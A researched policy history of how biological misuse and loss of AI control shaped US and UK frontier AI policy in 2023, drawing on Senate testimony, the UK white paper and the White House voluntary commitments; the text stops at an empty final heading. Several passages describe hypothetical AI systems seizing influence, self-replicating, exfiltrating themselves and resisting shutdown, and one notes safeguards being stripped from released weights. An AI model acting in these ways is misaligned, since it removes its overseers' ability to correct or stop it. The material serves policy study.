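# How biological misuse came to the front of US and UK frontier AI policy in 2023

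## What did AI policy in Washington and London cover before 2023, and what changed that year?

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to help cause harm with biological agents, such as viruses, bacteria or toxins. In 2023 the US and UK governments wrote their first policies on the most capable AI models, and officials in both countries cited this danger as one of their main reasons for acting. They also discussed the danger that humans might lose control of AI systems. Until then, government papers on AI in both countries had dealt mostly with matters such as biased hiring software, unfair credit decisions and privacy.

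### The two dangers, and the terms officials used

In a case of misuse, a person intends harm and an AI system helps. For example, a man who wants to start an outbreak might ask a chatbot why he can't get a bacterium to grow. A useful answer would bring him closer to starting one, even though the chatbot would be working as its makers built it to.

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without an attack and without anyone intending it. For example, an electricity company might put an AI system in charge of its grid and lay off the engineers who used to run it. Ten years later, the system might be making choices the company dislikes, and nobody could take back the grid without a long blackout.

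*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit late that year, describes this gradual handover as one of two routes to loss of control. In the other, an AI system itself acts to gain influence and reduce human control. The system would need both a disposition to act this way and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, or from a malicious person who gives it a harmful objective, so one case can involve both misuse and loss of control. The UK government recorded that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and that many others thought it a real possibility, perhaps a permanent and catastrophic one.

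Officials usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN, the standard government category for weapons of mass destruction. A policy on "CBRN risks" therefore covers biological misuse along with the other three.

In 2023 the UK government used the term "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. At the time, these were mainly large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but which models qualify changes as the technology improves. The term excludes specialised systems, however powerful, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

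Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with existing tools such as web search. If 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 15 out of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points. A chatbot's answer can look alarming but provide no uplift if it only repeats a textbook that people can already find in a library. The UK government conceded that studies of frontier AI in science did not yet control for web search.

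Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour or dangerous capabilities out of it. A biologist might spend several days posing as an attacker to see how much help a model will give her. If she succeeds, the developer knows that the model can provide that help. The developer learns less if she fails, because another tester might have phrased the request better, and users often discover capabilities that pre-release tests missed.

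Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The UK government estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade. With more compute and data, models get better at predicting the next word in a fairly regular way, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which skills will come with the improvement. Compute is therefore a rough proxy for danger, but it appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

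### The documents that the two governments started from

Two American documents and one British one show where AI policy stood before it changed in 2023. None of them created a legal duty.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the earliest of these documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022. OSTP's introductory post, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), describes civil-rights harms: patient-care systems that proved unsafe or biased, and hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities. Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, described a 73-page text built on five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The last comes nearest to the subject of control, but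 it concerns a patient or job applicant who would rather deal with a person than a machine. The first may require a company or agency to withdraw an unsafe system, which OSTP assumed it could do. None of the five covers weapons or systems that their operators cannot stop. The trade note *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022) highlighted the document's disclaimer that it is non-binding and is not US government policy.

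The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, followed in January 2023 with a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The pages on framing and ranking risks name no class of weapon, but in them NIST tells developers and deployers to safely stop work on any system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks well enough. Elsewhere, NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended function, or to have a human step in.

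That is closer to loss of control than anything in the Blueprint's principles, though it has little force. NIST declined to prescribe how much risk is tolerable and left the judgement to each organisation, so a developer that saw no catastrophic risk in its own model had no reason to stop. NIST also suggested giving higher initial priority to systems that deal directly with people or train on sensitive personal data, but neither feature determines how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

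The British document is the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal policy statement, here open for consultation) published on 29 March. Ministers proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply five general principles within their own fields, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation. The white paper illustrates the risks with six imagined cases, none of them biological: a pornographic deepfake, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, a biased credit tool, household devices that record conversations, disinformation, and cyberattacks by people with little skill. It includes autonomy in its definition of AI, but treats it mainly as a legal problem, because it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome when a system decides without ongoing human control.

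The paper nevertheless mentions both dangers that became prominent later in the year, in one sentence about a proposed central team that would monitor risks across the economy. The team's work would include "high impact but low probability" risks, and the paper gives two examples without ranking them, "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence or AI biosecurity risks". Artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical AI that could match humans across most intellectual work, and an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival. One sentence is weak evidence that the government had a considered view, and a draft register of AI risks was not due until at least twelve months after publication. Still, a researcher in a programme run partly by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called the sentence encouraging.

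The UK government judged that it would be premature to regulate large language models specifically. It did raise the possibility of monitoring them through training compute, which it considered much easier to assess than data or talent, and of legally requiring developers of models above a certain size to report to the government. The UK had still not legislated when the United States adopted a reporting rule based on compute seven months later.

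### The public argument of spring 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, then published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It described laboratories in a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It also posed four questions, none of which mentioned weapons. They were about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

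On 29 March, the day the UK white paper came out, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, signed the open letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, so the demand was narrower than many took it to be. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Some critics objected that such warnings distracted from harms already happening, a complaint that the UK government was still recording in the autumn.

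On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a much shorter statement. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had left Google that month, and by the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and the three heads had not signed the March letter, a call for laboratories such as these three to stop work. The May statement proposed no specific action and mentioned pandemics only as a comparison. It also did not explain how AI might cause extinction, so a reader could take it as a warning about systems that escape control, about people who use AI to kill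 on a large scale, or about both.

Both governments moved quickly from that point. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a review of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that ChatGPT's arrival had fed concern that the UK's approach might be insufficient, and that London responded with a summit and an AI Safety Institute but did not regulate the development of frontier models. The White House began with voluntary commitments from seven companies, then issued an executive order. The privacy group EPIC thought the commitments too weak (*White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023).

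| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs holds a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI. |
| 22 March | Date of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. |
| 29 March | The UK government publishes its white paper on AI regulation. |
| 24 April | The UK government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. |
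| 16 May | A Senate Judiciary subcommittee hears Sam Altman of OpenAI. |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement. |
| 7 June | The UK government announces that it will host a summit on AI safety. |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House. |
| 25 July | The same Senate Judiciary subcommittee hears Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. |
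| 12 September | Eight more companies join the voluntary commitments. |
| 25–26 October | The UK government publishes *Frontier AI*, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute. |
| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, in England, and issue the Bletchley Declaration. |

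## What did laboratory leaders tell the US Senate about biological weapons?

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two or three years. Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, had spoken more briefly about biological weapons to another Senate committee in March, and so had Sam Altman of OpenAI at a hearing in May. The May and July hearings were mostly about other subjects, including elections, jobs, privacy, musicians' rights and the power of large companies.

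### Jason Matheny's testimony in March

RAND is a non-profit research organisation, not an AI laboratory. It runs three research centres for the Department of Defense and one for the Department of Homeland Security. Matheny had worked at the White House and directed the agency that develops new technology for the US intelligence services. On 8 March he testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Its chairman, Gary Peters, opened the hearing by speaking about biased AI systems and misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news site MeriTalk.

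In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) gave three examples of threats for which he thought the United States was unprepared: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. He expected the government to struggle with them for several reasons. Companies drive AI development, often outside the national security system, and move faster than officials can write policy. Most of the people able to assess the technology work in the private sector. Intelligence agencies also cannot reliably tell harmless use of AI from malicious use by outward signs. This is a serious problem in biology, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may need to know the same things about a virus.

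The last of his eight recommendations was more investment in biosecurity and biodefence, because AI might help someone design pathogens (organisms that cause disease) far more destructive than those in nature. This called for public spending and would have placed no duty on AI developers. His proposals for the technology itself were more general. He suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI and consider tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for. His closest reference to loss of control was a suggestion that federal agencies, when they buy or develop AI, require measures to stop it from misbehaving because of accidents or adversaries.

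Matheny cited no study for his point about pathogens, so senators who read his statement had to rely on his standing. His footnotes do give sources for what he said about American leadership in AI, China's plans and military AI. The statement ran to only three pages, so he may have had evidence that he left out.

He also raised biology with other committees. On 28 February, eight days before the hearing, Matheny (2023), in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, described advances in synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) and in AI as two significant threats to national security. On 19 April, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that he was kept up at night by the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which the country had no reliable defence. He thought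 such weapons would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quoted him that day on the same three threats he had named in March.

Amodei later cited Matheny's March testimony as having raised similar concerns, but the two men described somewhat different dangers. Matheny wrote of pathogens worse than anything in nature, and help designing those would mostly benefit an attacker who already has a skilled laboratory. Amodei worried about people who lack the skill to make a biological weapon at all.

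### Sam Altman before the Judiciary subcommittee in May

On 16 May the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the first in a series of hearings on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI.

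The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening remarks, Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above "a threshold of capabilities". He didn't say which capabilities he meant and gave only partial answers when two senators pressed him later.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that some "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, intentionally or not, and asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, with independent experts to check compliance. One test he suggested was whether a model could "self-replicate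 and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and move the copies off its developer's computers.

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman which capabilities concerned him. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman was reluctant to answer. He said lawmakers could regulate AI systems by the amount of computing power they use, but he preferred thresholds based on what the systems can do. His first example was a model that can persuade or manipulate people. He said a model able to help create "novel biological agents" would also be a great threshold.

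Altman offered help with biological agents as a trigger for regulation only when a senator pressed him, and he named persuasion first. Under his plan, whether a developer needed a licence would depend on how capable its models were in general, and a self-replication test would then help decide whether it could release a particular model. Both ideas concerned the future. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that he wanted licensing because the technology was heading towards artificial general intelligence, not because of what models could do at the time.

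The witnesses also disagreed about whether to create an agency to apply any threshold. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pressed her about licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. Marcus supported a new agency and suggested a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. A developer would have to show that the benefits of its system outweighed the harms before releasing it to millions of people.

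Most of the hearing was about other topics, and none of the first nine senators to question the witnesses mentioned biological weapons. Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to predict and then change what voters think. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it had directed voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had obtained a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks and asked how OpenAI would pay the artists whose work it used. Graham and Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked about legal liability. They did not want to repeat what Congress had done with Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post.

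Many of Blumenthal's own questions were about jobs. He quoted an old remark in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered at some length about employment. Marcus pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the committee what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways. Although he had been asked directly about the worst case, he did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

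Altman was more forthcoming outside the hearing room. When Fox News asked him for an example of "scary AI", he first named a system that could design new pathogens, then one that could hack into computers (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*). Few of the day's reports dwelt on this. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) opened with how unusual it was for a company head to ask for rules, and CNN (2023) covered the exchange on jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) discussed the remark about self-replication, which it read as a hint at systems that might manipulate people into ceding control.

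### What Amodei put in writing for the July hearing

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee ten weeks later. He had worked at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He submitted a long written statement and then gave a short speech, and several of his most important points about priorities are only in the written statement.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, sorted the risks of AI into three classes:

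- Short-term risks are already here or about to arrive. They include bias, breaches of privacy, copyright problems, factual errors and propaganda.
- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years. By then AI systems might be so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse them to cause destruction on a large scale, particularly through biology. The same skills could change the balance of power between nations.
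- Long-term risks, to which he gave no date, would come from systems with more autonomy and more ability to act in the world. People might find such systems increasingly hard to control. In the extreme case, a powerful enough system without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole.

He sorted the risks by when they might arrive rather than by cause, so misuse appears in more than one class. He wrote that highly autonomous systems could also be misused or make catastrophic mistakes. He admitted that some concerns, such as the effect on employment, didn't fit neatly into any class.

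Amodei asked senators to focus on medium-term risks, above all in biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether language models could supply specialised knowledge that an attacker can't find in textbooks or on Google. He wrote that the models could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He described the work only in outline and offered senators private briefings.

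Amodei also saw a substantial risk that, if developers took no precautions, AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps in two to three years. He called this a straightforward extrapolation and based it on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was rising by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He measured a system's power roughly by multiplying the three together. On his figures, power would grow by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year, and by 30 to 8,000 over two to three years.

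That is a very wide range, and it describes what developers put into a model. Predicting a biological weapon from it means assuming that the extra power will bring the particular knowledge an attacker lacks. It might well, since the models of 2023 already had some of it. But the models might gain different skills, and some steps might depend more on laboratory practice than on knowledge. Amodei had a reasonable case for testing the next models but a weaker one for saying when the danger would come.

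Amodei also said that Anthropic had trained its models to be less likely to answer dangerous biological questions and had built systems to detect users who broke its rules. He did not think this would be enough, even if other careful companies did the same, because someone could build a model from scratch, steal one from a company's servers or adapt a powerful model that a developer had released openly.

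### How he ranked biological misuse and loss of control

Amodei wanted new models to pass a series of safety tests during development and before release. He wrote that national security risks, such as the misuse of biology, computer systems or radiological materials, should have "top priority in testing" because they were near and severe. The tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, as well as whether autonomous systems could escape control. He named the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, as one group trying to develop tests of this last risk.

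His reason was mainly practical. He had signed the May statement on extinction risk, and he told senators that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but were at least potentially real. They were also abstract and distant, so they were hard to address through policy. He thought it might be best to deal with nearer risks first, because these could serve as practice for the later ones.

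This argument is stronger for some parts of the work than for others. A government needs staff who understand the models, access to them before release and the power to block a dangerous one, whether it is testing for biological misuse or dealing with loss of control. Safeguards against misuse are less useful against loss of control. A company can reduce biological misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests and by banning users who keep making them. Neither measure does much about a system that acts against its developer's wishes without being asked to, so a government could become good at preventing misuse and still have little idea how to begin dealing with loss of control.

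Amodei conceded that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this might be necessary because AI systems are difficult to control, even for developers who put safety first.

The rest of his recommendations served both purposes. He asked Congress to protect the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on company servers, to keep the technology from hostile groups. He also asked for money to improve the science of testing AI, which he considered far less mature than the testing of cars or aircraft. He suggested that NIST, the federal standards agency, oversee it.

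### What the witnesses said aloud in July

The official record of the 25 July hearing is another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening speech, Amodei mentioned all three classes of risk and then spoke almost entirely about biology. He left out the request for top priority, the proposal to test for escape and the idea of treating nearer risks as practice. Senators who only listened to the speech heard that medium-term risks were alarming because they were both near and severe, but not how he proposed to deal with long-term ones.

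He also made the biological warning a little stronger when he spoke. He had written that the forecast applied if appropriate safeguards were lacking, and that AI could widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large attack. When he spoke, he left the condition out of that sentence and referred to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He still said that the help from current systems was incomplete and unreliable, and he went on to describe Anthropic's own safeguards.

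Under questioning, he told Blumenthal that the risks from truly autonomous models would take longer than two to three years to arrive but "might not be a whole lot more than that", and he later said much the same to Hawley. This is in tension with the written statement, which approached these long-term risks indirectly partly because they were distant. If autonomous systems might follow only a year or two after the biological danger, there would be little time to practise before they arrived.

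Yoshua Bengio emphasized loss of control more. He listed discrimination as an immediate risk and disinformation as a growing one, and described "loss of control of superhuman AIs" as even more concerning. He and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but had come to believe it might arrive within a few years or decades. He said severe harm could come from people who used AI for bad ends or from a system that developed strategies at odds with human values.

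Bengio asked governments to consider who has access to a powerful system, whether it acts as intended, how intelligent it is and how much it can affect the world. He called for licences, independent audits and much more safety research. Because some people would break any rule, he also wanted secure laboratories, supervised by several countries, to develop defences against "rogue" AI systems. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely to appear. He said this figure came from his calculations but didn't explain them at that point, so it is best read as a sign of how much he thought regulation could help.

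Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, devoted most of his speech to control. He recalled that the mathematician Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines more capable than themselves to take control, and said the field had largely ignored him. Russell said the core problem is that an AI system may pursue an objective that its designers have specified badly. He gave the example of social media algorithms, which companies trained to maximise clicks and which learned to do so by manipulating users. He considered the problem worse with large language models because nobody knew what their objectives were. His written statement, which his research centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), describes the problem as how to keep power permanently over entities that will become more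 powerful than people.

Russell proposed measures against both dangers. He wanted a switch that would shut a system down if it broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted regulators to force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Companies would have a strong reason to understand their products, because a company that couldn't show the violation would never happen again could go out of business. Unlike Amodei, he did not suggest dealing with weapons before loss of control.

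### Which subjects senators took up

Blumenthal engaged with the two dangers more than any other senator, and he often treated them as one. In his opening remarks he said that people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary". He said the image that held their attention was of an out-of-control machine that copied itself and perhaps created pandemic viruses, by design or by mistake. He noted that some witnesses expected the worst biological dangers in about two years. He also called for a new agency that would write rules and pay for research on defences against out-of-control systems, including systems that resist being turned off.

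Blumenthal's first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election. He returned to the more extreme dangers in the second round, when he asked about a superhuman AI that might "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. In this scenario, humans lose control of an AI and it uses a biological weapon. Amodei's written statement does not treat this as a separate category. Blumenthal also said that the witnesses all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio corrected him, saying it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

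Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities for legislation. He thought a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI would be a dystopia, and he questioned Amodei closely about Google's stake in Anthropic. On national security, he asked about chips and what would happen to AI production if China invaded Taiwan. He also raised the low pay of workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual material for OpenAI.

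Four senators questioned witnesses at both hearings. Only Blumenthal's subjects moved noticeably towards the two dangers between May and July.

| Senator | Subjects raised on 16 May | Subjects raised on 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Jobs, voice cloning, labels showing how accurate a model is | Elections, out-of-control AI, pandemic viruses, a new agency |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Manipulation of voters, targeted advertising | Corporate power, chips and Taiwan, overseas labour |
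| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | False election information, payment for local news | Election deepfakes, telephone scams, researchers' access to data |
| Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Musicians' copyright, privacy | Children's safety online, privacy, musicians' income |

The choice of witnesses probably explains part of Blumenthal's shift. In May he heard from two company representatives and a critic who was mainly worried about unreliable systems and disinformation. In July all three witnesses had written about catastrophic risks, and he said that their statements had reinforced the public's fears. He still saw no prospect of the pause in AI development that some experts wanted, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

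### How the press and others reported 25 July

The main news agency report, by Diane Bartz of Reuters, focused on biology and was headlined *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. The headline fits Amodei's speech better than the senators' remarks. Bartz quoted two senators, Blumenthal on human extinction and Hawley on safeguards to ensure that AI was good for the American people, and neither quotation was about a biological attack. She also quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps", but ended the quotation just before he added that they did so incompletely and unreliably. Later in the report, she included his view that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon.

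The Washington Times (2023) also led with bioweapons. Its reporter kept more of the structure of Amodei's argument, explaining that he saw an existential risk in the long term but expected knowledge of bioweapons to spread sooner. Neither outlet opened with Bengio's or Russell's warnings about control. A forecast with a date and a familiar kind of weapon is easier to fit in a headline than an argument about badly specified objectives, and Amodei also had a new study to report.

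Interested parties emphasised different parts of the hearing. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, collected quotations on global security risks in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). It praised the discussion of existential risks and noted that the hearing had also covered privacy, misinformation and jobs. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarised his questions as being about large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moved overseas. Biological attack dominated Amodei's speech but was one of several subjects in the discussion that followed, although someone who read only the Reuters report would have thought it dominated the whole afternoon.

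### What Congress did next

Blumenthal had said he wanted to use the July hearing to write enforceable laws. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to make clear that the Section 230 shield does not protect AI companies. The bill would have made those companies easier to sue, but it contained no provisions specifically about weapons or control.

That same month, two other senators, Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced two bills on AI and biology. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether people could use AI, including openly released models, to develop new pathogens or biological and chemical weapons. Its companion, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, would have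 required the department to write a plan for responding to such threats.

These modest measures would have assigned work to a federal department without requiring any AI company to test a model, apply for a licence or hold back a release. Even so, both lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress also did not create the licensing agency that Altman had asked for or require the tests that Amodei had recommended.

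A Senate Judiciary Committee volume lists Brad Smith of Microsoft among the witnesses who testified on legislation before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on 12 September. Markey chaired a hearing on AI in health care on 8 November, nine days after President Biden signed his executive order. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also discussed biological risks in his testimony there, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023). He recommended that Congress build on the executive order to address the greatest dangers where AI and biology meet.

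On 6 December, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a forum on loss of control, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and a separate one on national security. Both were part of his AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings with companies, researchers and campaigners that were closed to reporters and the public. In May 2024, Schumer and the three senators who organised the forums with him published a roadmap for AI legislation, which made recommendations to Senate committees but placed no duties on developers.

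## What did the companies promise the White House they would test for?

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified to the Senate, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful future models for dangerous capabilities. Help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons came first on the list. Tool use and self-replication, the items closest to loss of control, came third and fourth. The promises were voluntary and carried no penalties.

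### The seven companies and their eight commitments

The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies agreed to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff
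4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should and shouldn't use them
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the companies didn't have to test anything they were already selling. It doesn't define "overall more powerful" or specify whether the frontier would stay where it was in July 2023 or rise with each new release.

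Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, commented on the announcement line by line in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Fist thought the promises were meaningful because the seven companies included most of those able to build a frontier model. He also pointed out that the promises did not cover new models that only matched GPT-4 and, apparently, excluded specialised systems, however powerful.

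The second exclusion matters for chemistry and biology. Caleb Withers, another commentator, recalled that researchers had reversed an AI tool for discovering medicines and used it to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. On Fist's reading, a company could release a tool like that without doing any of the promised tests.

### The five priorities for red-teaming

In the first commitment, the companies promised "significant attention" to five subjects, starting with biological, chemical and radiological risks. Testers would examine how a system could lower the barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using a weapon. This wording fits Amodei's worry about people who lack the skill to make a weapon, although "design" could also cover the worse-than-natural pathogens that Matheny had described. The list omits nuclear weapons, the fourth member of the usual CBRN group, without explanation.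 A company could still test for them, since the commitment's heading refers to national security concerns and "other safety areas".

Cyber capabilities come second. The text adds that a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities can also help defenders, so a company might want to keep it in a product. It does not say the same about biology, though biological capabilities also have both harmful and beneficial uses.

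The third subject is how a model interacts with other systems and uses tools, including whether it can control physical equipment. A chatbot that can order supplies and run a laboratory robot is more dangerous than one that only writes text. Withers mentioned a system built on GPT-4 that could plan and carry out scientific experiments, some of them involving the synthesis of chemical weapons. A person could misuse such a system, and people might also lose control of it if they found it hard to take back equipment that an AI was running.

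The fourth is whether models can copy themselves, or "self-replicate", which Altman had suggested testing in May. Of the items on the list, this is the closest to loss of control, because a developer that shuts down one copy of a model may be unable to reach the others. But a replication test measures only what a model can do, and the list includes no test of whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, misleads its testers or resists shutdown.

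Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination, come last. The seventh commitment is devoted to them and the sixth requires companies to report on them, so their position doesn't show that officials cared least about them.

The text doesn't describe its order as a ranking, so the administration's shorter summaries are better evidence of officials' priorities. The White House summed up the principle of safety partly as a duty to assess "potential biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks". Its fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA copied as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant sources of risk and then mentions broader societal effects. Both summaries list biology first, and neither includes tool use or self-replication.

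### What the companies still decided for themselves

In the first commitment, the companies promised to arrange internal and external tests for every major public release within the scope. They also promised to disclose their testing procedures and to support research into how models reach decisions and how to make them more robust against misuse.

Almost everything else was up to the company, which could choose the testers, decide how long they had and judge how much help with a weapon was too much. Nothing in the text prevented the company from releasing a model after testers found a serious danger. The promise to red-team also applied only to public releases, so it didn't cover a model that a company kept for its own use. Four days after his company made the commitments, Amodei asked senators to make such tests mandatory.

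Companies could also leave findings about dangerous capabilities out of their public reports if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible for biology, because an exact account of what a model got right might help an attacker, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

The companies promised to guard unreleased weights, but they could still choose to publish them. Scharre called this "a gaping hole", because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 that month, and he noted that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. A company could therefore test a model for biological misuse, train it to refuse dangerous requests and then publish its weights, which would let others undo that training.

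Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to all seven companies on 16 August, asking them to extend every commitment to their less capable models because the most widely used models can produce the most frequent misuse (Warner, 2023). He also asked them to promise to prevent certain abuses through development practices, licence terms and monitoring after release. The last abuse he named was the production of biological or chemical agents, after others such as sexual images made without consent and real-time facial recognition. These promises would have gone further than testing by requiring companies to try to stop the misuse.

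### What is known of the negotiations

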